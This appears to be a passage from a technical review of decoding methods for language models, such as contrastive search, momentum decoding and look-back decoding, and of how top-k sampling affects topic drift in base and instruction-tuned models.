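Measurements in *Momentum Decoding* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2022) count against the simplest explanation for why contrastive decoding stays closer to the prompt, which is that it sticks to probable tokens. With GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding chose the model's most probable token at about 36% of steps, compared with 42% to 49% for nucleus sampling and 45% to 53% for top-k sampling. Its text was about as predictable as top-k text, with a perplexity of 9.7 compared with 9.2 on news.

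### Turning up the prompt's influence

If the pull of the prompt raises prompt similarity, a decoder can amplify it without a second model. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, runs the same model with and without the prompt. In the form that *LoopCD* (2026) gives, the score is

$$\omega \log P(x \mid c,t) + (1-\omega)\log P(x \mid t)$$

This is the ordinary distribution when $\omega=1$. A larger $\omega$ multiplies each token's probability by $\left(P(x \mid c,t)/P(x \mid t)\right)^{\omega-1}$, which favours the tokens that the prompt makes more likely.

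Guidance can reduce wandering in a way that a cutoff can't, because it changes the odds among suitable tokens. On the flat step, 100 of the 500 suitable tokens could open a new subject, so the chance of a new subject at k=640 is about 20%. Suppose the prompt makes the 400 on-topic tokens three times as likely as they would be without it and has no effect on the other 100. Guidance then lowers this chance to 13% with $\omega=1.5$ and 8% with $\omega=2$. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one new subject falls from 89% to 74% and 55%, respectively.

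One of the baselines in *LoopCD* applies guidance only at steps where the entropy is above a threshold, which suits this example because a peaked step has few plausible tokens to choose between. The baseline replaces the missing prompt with the words "OUTPUT ERROR" and keeps the plausibility rule at 0.1. The experiments use reasoning problems, so they don't show whether it keeps a story on its subject. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference between a model's output with and without a supplied context. That paper deals with faithfulness to source material.

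### Contrastive search

Other methods replace the small model with the text's own history. Yixuan Su and colleagues introduced contrastive search in 2022, and despite the name it involves only one model. At each step it takes the k most probable tokens, runs each through the model to get a vector $h_v$, and compares that vector with those of all the earlier tokens. It then picks the token with the highest value of

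$$(1-\alpha)\,P(v) - \alpha \max_j s(h_v, h_{x_j})$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages loops, because a token that repeats earlier text has a vector much like one already there. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this assumes the vectors point in many different directions. If they were all nearly parallel, every candidate would get about the same penalty.

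Contrastive search is also deterministic, but it had lower prompt similarity than k=50 in all six settings that Li and colleagues tested, by 0.02 to 0.09. The formula suggests that the penalty is the cause. On the flat step, the first term is at most 0.0018 for every candidate, so the penalty almost alone determines the choice. It pushes the text away from everything written so far, including the prompt.

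Contrastive search doesn't sample at random, but its output still depends heavily on k. Garces Arias and colleagues ran it on seven models with α=0.6. When they raised k from 5 to 50, average perplexity rose from 5 to 30 and MAUVE fell from 74 to 29 out of 100. Ordinary top-k sampling at k=50 had a perplexity of only 9. Contrastive search gave much stranger text than random sampling at k=50 because its penalty tends to select odd tokens. At α=1, where probability no longer affects the choice among candidates, perplexity at k=50 was above 300. The researchers recommend α=0.6 with k at 5 or 10.

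### Momentum decoding

Lan, Su and colleagues designed momentum decoding as an alternative that needs less computation. It takes the most probable token unless that token is already in the text. If it is, the method scores each of the five most probable tokens by subtracting a penalty from its probability. The penalty grows with the length of the earlier sequence that the token would repeat: 0.2 for one token, 0.6 for two, 0.8 for three and 1.0 for four or more. Since no probability exceeds 1, the last penalty effectively bans repeating four tokens in a row. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this is undesirable, because people sometimes repeat such sequences for good reason.

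GPT-2 XL followed greedy decoding at 74% to 78% of steps under this rule. Four native speakers judged which of two texts a person was more likely to have written, considering coherence, fluency and interest. They preferred momentum decoding to nucleus sampling by 57% to 42% on news, 60% to 39% on Wikipedia and 59% to 40% on stories. They preferred it to contrastive decoding by similar margins of 57% to 40%, 63% to 33% and 58% to 39%. This suggests the judges would have rated contrastive decoding and nucleus sampling about equal overall, but they never compared the two directly. Against contrastive search, momentum decoding did worse on news, slightly better on Wikipedia and equally well on stories.

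Lan and colleagues print a pair of samples that begin with Slovakia knocking Italy out of the football World Cup. The contrastive search sample moves to an invented match-fixing scandal. The momentum decoding sample stays with the tournament but soon contradicts its opening, stating that Italy has qualified with a win over Croatia. All the judges preferred the momentum decoding sample despite the contradiction.

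### Look-back decoding

Look-back decoding is the only one of these methods with a step for detecting when a text drifts off the topic of its prompt. In *Look-back Decoding for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use KL divergence to compare next-token distributions instead of single tokens. They found that the distribution in a looping text soon comes very close to one from an earlier step. When they switched a text to the continuation of a different passage, its distributions stayed much further from the prompt's than they do in a human continuation.

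At each step, the method first finds the smallest divergence between the current distribution and those at recent steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}^{t}_{\min} = \min_{j<t} \mathrm{KL}\left(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<j})\right)$$

If this is above a threshold, there is no sign of a loop, and the method takes the most probable token. Otherwise it samples from the 5 to 10 most probable tokens. For each of these, it computes the distribution that would follow and finds that distribution's smallest divergence from the distribution at any step in the prompt. Tokens with a smaller divergence are more likely to be chosen. For example, a token with a divergence of 3 is $e^2$, or about seven, times as likely as one with a divergence of 5.

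Top-k sampling draws at random at every step, whereas look-back decoding does so only when the text risks looping, and it then favours tokens that lead back towards the prompt. When Xu and colleagues gave the same candidate tokens equal chances instead, prompt similarity on Wikipedia text fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with GPT-2 XL and from 0.65 to 0.52 with OPT-6.7B.

Three evaluators compared look-back decoding with contrastive search on 50 prompts for each of two models. Their instructions defined coherence partly as staying consistent with the prompt's topics and avoiding abrupt drift. They preferred look-back decoding for coherence by 57% to 27% with GPT-2 XL and by 53% to 31% with OPT-6.7B. They also preferred it for fluency, by a smaller margin. The human evaluation did not include top-k or nucleus sampling.

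Xu and colleagues also measured the prompt similarity of human continuations, which Li and colleagues didn't report.

| | Wikipedia | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Nucleus sampling, GPT-2 XL | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Contrastive search, GPT-2 XL | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Look-back decoding, GPT-2 XL | 0.65 | 0.52 |

On Wikipedia, nucleus sampling strays further from the prompt than people do, and look-back decoding comes close to the human level. On stories, people stray about as far as nucleus sampling does, so look-back decoding's much higher score may mean it sticks too closely to the premise. Contrastive decoding's score of 0.69 on Wikipedia is probably above the human level too, although the two studies used different passages.

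Xu and colleagues also show that drift can occur without randomness. They gave two GPT-3 models a passage about a man who died of "an attack of acute indigestion" and whose funeral drew three thousand people. With greedy decoding, the smaller model continued with the authorities investigating how an intruder had entered the house and "what role he played in the attack". The meaning of "attack" had changed from an illness to an assault, and the topic changed with it. The larger model named a plausible synagogue and then switched to a list of Wikipedia categories. Greedy decoding is top-k sampling with k=1, so a smaller k could not have prevented these errors.

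### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly propose variations on these methods instead of repeating the original comparisons. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) argues that a single small model may expose only a narrow range of the ways a text goes wrong, and uses several. Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues (2025) object that contrastive search takes too much computation and depends on well-chosen settings, and in *GUARD* they adjust the method to the model's uncertainty. Lan and colleagues had reported that contrastive search takes more than four times as much computation as greedy decoding, and contrastive decoding five times as much.

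Evaluations have also moved away from measuring topic. *Context-Enhanced Contrastive Search for Improved LLM Text Generation* (2025) reports better "coherence" than the original contrastive search, but its score is average log-probability, which rewards predictable text. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compares that kind of score with human ratings. Two people rated each of 250 continuations that Qwen2.5-7B generated using five decoding methods, including top-k sampling and contrastive search. Ratings were higher for texts whose repetition over time resembled that of human writing (rank correlation 0.54). For predictability over time, the correlation was only 0.15. The ratings were for overall quality, not for staying on topic.

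## Does k matter less in larger and instruction-tuned models?

Evidence so far suggests that k matters less in larger and instruction-tuned models, and tuning seems to account for more of the change than size does. An instruction-tuned model has far fewer likely tokens to choose from at each step, so raising k changes its text less. The effect is strongest in maths and code and weaker in stories, where drift matters most. Almost all of this evidence concerns how varied or accurate the text is, not whether it stays on topic.

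A base model, such as GPT-2, has only learned to predict text. Developers usually tune base models further, first on example instructions with good answers, then by reinforcement learning or a similar method that makes the answers people prefer more probable.

### Why it should matter less

A better model should give unsuitable tokens less probability, so it can write more before it reaches a given risk of drawing one. Suppose it gave each unsuitable token in the earlier peaked step a fifth of its former probability. The chance of drawing one would fall from 1.0% to 0.2% at k=40 and from 2.5% to 0.5% at k=640. Over 500 such steps, the chance of drawing at least one would still be 63% at k=40 and 92% at k=640, almost the same as over 100 steps with the original model.

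The results are more favourable if texts can recover from a slip. If a slip lasts ten steps on average, the share of texts off course settles at about 2% for k=40 and 5% for k=640, compared with 9% and 20% for the original model.

A better model's tail need not disappear. In the five base models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested on human-written passages, the 50 most probable tokens held 92% of the probability on average, leaving 8% for the rest. The human writers chose a token from outside the top 50 at 8.1% of steps, so the tail as a whole had about the right weight, at least on human text. The harm must come mostly from how a model divides that weight among thousands of tokens, since people pick the tokens that fit and a sampler often doesn't.

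Instruction tuning makes the next-token distribution peaked at more steps. At those steps, a fixed k keeps more tokens than necessary, but the extra tokens have so little probability that the sampler rarely draws them.

### More pretraining and larger models

The earliest comparison is between the two story models from 2019, GPT-2 and the Fusion Model. See and colleagues measured prompt ranking accuracy, which is how well a model can match a human-written story to its premise. GPT-2 scored 80.2% and the Fusion Model 39.8%. GPT-2 had less than half the Fusion Model's 255 million parameters but was trained on 45 times as much text.

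The two models also have different architectures, and See and colleagues suspect that the way GPT-2 attends to the prompt explains its advantage. The scores are a little uncertain, because Fan and colleagues had reported only 16.3% for the same Fusion Model, a difference that may come from changes to the code.

GPT-2 followed its prompt more closely than the other model, but k was no less important for repetition. At equal k, the two models repeated themselves almost equally often, and See and colleagues describe the difference between them as negligible compared with the effect of k.

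In 2022 measurements, model size alone made little difference to prompt similarity. Li and colleagues, who introduced contrastive decoding, found a similarity of 0.56 for GPT-2 XL and 0.57 for GPT-3 Davinci under sampling, though Davinci is more than a hundred times as large. At k=50, GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, which is nearly nine times as large, score the same on news (0.64) and stories (0.51), and within 0.03 of each other on Wikipedia.

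Greedy decoding benefited more from model size. GPT-3 Davinci repeated 40% of its four-word runs, compared with 71% for GPT-2 XL. Both rates are far too high, but the drop suggests that size may reduce the problems of a small k before it does much to reduce those of a large k.

Models from one family also tend to have similar top candidates. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared the ten most probable tokens across the sizes of GPT-2 and found that, on average, about seven were the same. The newer Qwen2-7B ranked human choices higher than GPT-2 XL did in one example, a news report from January 2026 that was too recent for either model to have seen. On that report, k=10 would have excluded 24.6% of the writer's tokens with GPT-2 XL and 14.8% with Qwen2-7B.

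### What tuning does to the next-token distribution

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how many choices a model effectively has at each step by raising *e* to the average entropy per token. They call the result the branching factor. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Across the Llama models they studied, tuning usually cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Tuning had a much larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

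Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the same quantity on three newer pairs of models. For each of four kinds of task, they took 100 prompts and generated 100 outputs per prompt, at temperature 1 with k=100. Each cell in the table gives the base model's number first, then the tuned model's.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
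|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Code | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

Tuned models have a branching factor (the effective number of choices per token) of two or three in stories, and barely more than one in maths and code. k can still matter in stories because the branching factor is an average, and at some steps many tokens may be about equally likely. If one step in five had 50 equally likely tokens and the other four had only one, the branching factor would be 2.2, about the same as for the tuned Gemma model's stories. Using k=10 instead of k=50 at the steps with 50 likely tokens would give quite different texts.

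Much of the drop comes from the earliest stage of tuning, when the model learns from example answers. In one model that Yang and colleagues followed through training, the branching factor on stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after this stage, and only a little further, to 2.17, after reinforcement learning. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, though, the later stage accounted for more of the drop.

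Yang and colleagues also had a base model write most of an answer, and let a small tuned model supply one word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped after them. They think that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would have been confident anyway. If they are right, the right opening could also make a base model less sensitive to k.

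### Fewer choices, including good ones

Tuning removes some good choices. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tests models on choosing a number, with thirty equally acceptable answers. An ideal model would give each answer 3.3% of the probability. Several base models came close, including OLMo-2 7B, which gave its most likely number 4.5%. Tuning lowered the entropy in every pair of base and tuned models, and some tuned models almost always picked the same number.

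Longer answers also become more alike after instruction tuning. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B answered 200 questions ten times each at temperature 1. When the answers were grouped by shared word pairs, the base model averaged 9.3 groups per question and the tuned model 3.6. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group. Two answers that make the same point in different words count as different, so these figures probably overstate the base model's variety of ideas.

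Instruction tuning resembles a small k in that both make the output more predictable and less varied. Raising k on a tuned model restores only part of that variety, because the model gives the other tokens too little probability.

### What changes when the cutoff changes

In the most direct test of a loose cutoff on current models, Yang and colleagues had Llama models reason through science and maths exam questions, once with nucleus sampling at p=0.9 and once with no cutoff. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at temperature 1.

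| Model | p=0.9 | No cutoff | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 57.5 | 50.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 72.0 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 77.5 | 75.9 | 1.6 |

The large tuned model lost very little accuracy, while the large untuned model and the small tuned model lost much more. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the differences among the first three rows could be chance, but the gap between them and the last row is less likely to be. Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling settings barely affect tuned models. That fits the 70B model better than the 8B one, which lost a fifth of its accuracy when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the cutoff.

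DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, lost 3.0 points without the cutoff. The ordinary tuned 8B model lost more than twice as much.

Khanbayov and Kurban, whose method of pairing texts came up earlier, tested six models, including several sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 4B and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Across 39 sampler settings, the strictest and the loosest gave different text in at least 99.8% of paired runs. That isn't surprising, since the strictest is almost the same as greedy decoding and the loosest is full sampling. Two values of k are often much closer. These are their results for Qwen3-1.7B on 200 grade-school maths problems, with five paired runs for each and a limit of 256 tokens:

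| Values of k | Pairs that diverged | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 80 | 52% | 0.3 |
| 10 and 320 | 54% | 0.3 |
| 80 and 320 | 17% | 0.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy is distinguishable from zero. Some of the texts also diverged only after the model had answered, because it kept writing until it reached the length limit.

The last row implies that the tokens ranked 81 to 320 hardly mattered. If the chance of diverging were the same at every step, it would be about one in 1,300. For comparison, the base models that Garcés Arias and colleagues ran on human prose gave the top 10 tokens 82% of the probability and the top 50 tokens 92%. A draw with k=50 would therefore land outside the top 10 about one step in nine, and half of pairs would diverge within six steps.

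That difference can't be attributed to tuning alone. Maths solutions leave much less freedom than prose, and Qwen3 was continuing its own text while the base models were continuing someone else's. Khanbayov and Kurban also point out that truncation rules were designed for open-ended writing, which they didn't test.

### Which values of k people use

Developers of open-weight models mostly suggest small values of k. In 2025, Alibaba recommended k=20 in its model card for Qwen3, and Google released Gemma 3 with k=64. Both combined top-k with nucleus sampling at p=0.95, so k only sets an upper limit on the number of tokens kept. On the peaked step, p=0.95 leaves two or three tokens whether k is 20 or 64, so the choice between them matters only on flatter steps.

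Users of commercial models have less control over sampling. In 2025, Anthropic's API let users set k, as did Google's for some models, while OpenAI's let them set temperature and p but not k. The provider's defaults apply to any setting users can't change.

Software can also apply a cutoff the user didn't set. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that their generation software's default settings may have made the cutoffs in their main experiment stricter than the ones they chose. Anyone comparing values of k should check for other active cutoffs, since a hidden limit of 50 would make k=100 and k=1,000 equivalent.

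### Where a large k still does harm

**Base models** still have a substantial tail, and the exam results suggest that size alone doesn't make it safe to sample from. By Cheng and colleagues' measure, a base model writing a story has about four to nine effective choices per token, so the earlier GPT-2 experiments probably apply better to base models than to chat models.

Instruction tuning offers much less protection at high temperatures, even with a small k. *Min-k Sampling* reports a test of k=20 on 500 creative writing prompts, in which another language model judged each text against one from greedy decoding. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 50.8% of these comparisons at temperature 1 and 1.4% at temperature 3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct won 50.0% and 13.8% at those temperatures.

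At the peaked step, the chance of sampling an unsuitable token is about 0.5% with k=20 and temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 3 increases it to 41%, although the 20 candidates stay the same. This happens because a temperature of 3 replaces each probability with its cube root before rescaling, so a token with a probability of 0.00027 goes from about 3,300 times less likely than the top token to only 15 times less likely.

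On grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 93.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 92.5% at temperature 3, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.4% to 9.9%. Presumably the Qwen model gives the right token such a large lead over the others that it stays well ahead even when temperature 3 reduces the ratio between their probabilities to its cube root. That lead is much smaller in stories, where the same Qwen model collapsed.

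Tuned models write longer stories, which gives them more chances to change the subject. Over a whole story, Gemma-3-12B's total entropy was 29% higher after tuning, even though its branching factor had fallen by three quarters. If the gap between k=80 and k=320 stayed at 0.07% per step, as in the maths problems, 17% of pairs of outputs would diverge within 256 tokens and about 78% within 2,000. The real figure for stories is probably higher, because they have more steps where the next-token distribution is flat.

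The few uncertain steps left in a tuned model may also matter more. Cheng and colleagues measured, for each prompt, how much a model's outputs differ in meaning and how uncertain the model is per token. The link between the two was nearly three times as strong in tuned models, after controlling for the length and kind of text. So those steps may be mostly ones where the choice of token changes the meaning, not just the wording. But this is a correlation across prompts, and an open-ended prompt could easily raise both quantities.

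Some evidence points the other way, since uncertainty no longer seems to climb as a text gets longer, at least with a moderate cutoff. At k=100, Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token fell with length in base models and stayed steadier in tuned ones. Yang and colleagues also found that entropy fell with p=0.9. Cao and colleagues found rising curves, but they sampled without a cutoff. However, the averages at later positions include only texts that haven't ended, and looping texts from base models may be among the last to end, which could lower those averages.

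Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens to see how a model responds to a context it would never have written. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued. The fall suggests that the model regained confidence, but not that it stayed on topic, because a model can be just as confident about a new subject as about the original one.

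*ConWriter* (2026) tests strong current models and finds that longer stories usually contain more contradictions for their length, though some models had a lower error rate in stories four times as long. Contradictions are different from topic drift, and the comparison doesn't vary k, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from sampling. It does show that strong models still contradict themselves in long stories, which a smaller k may do little to fix.
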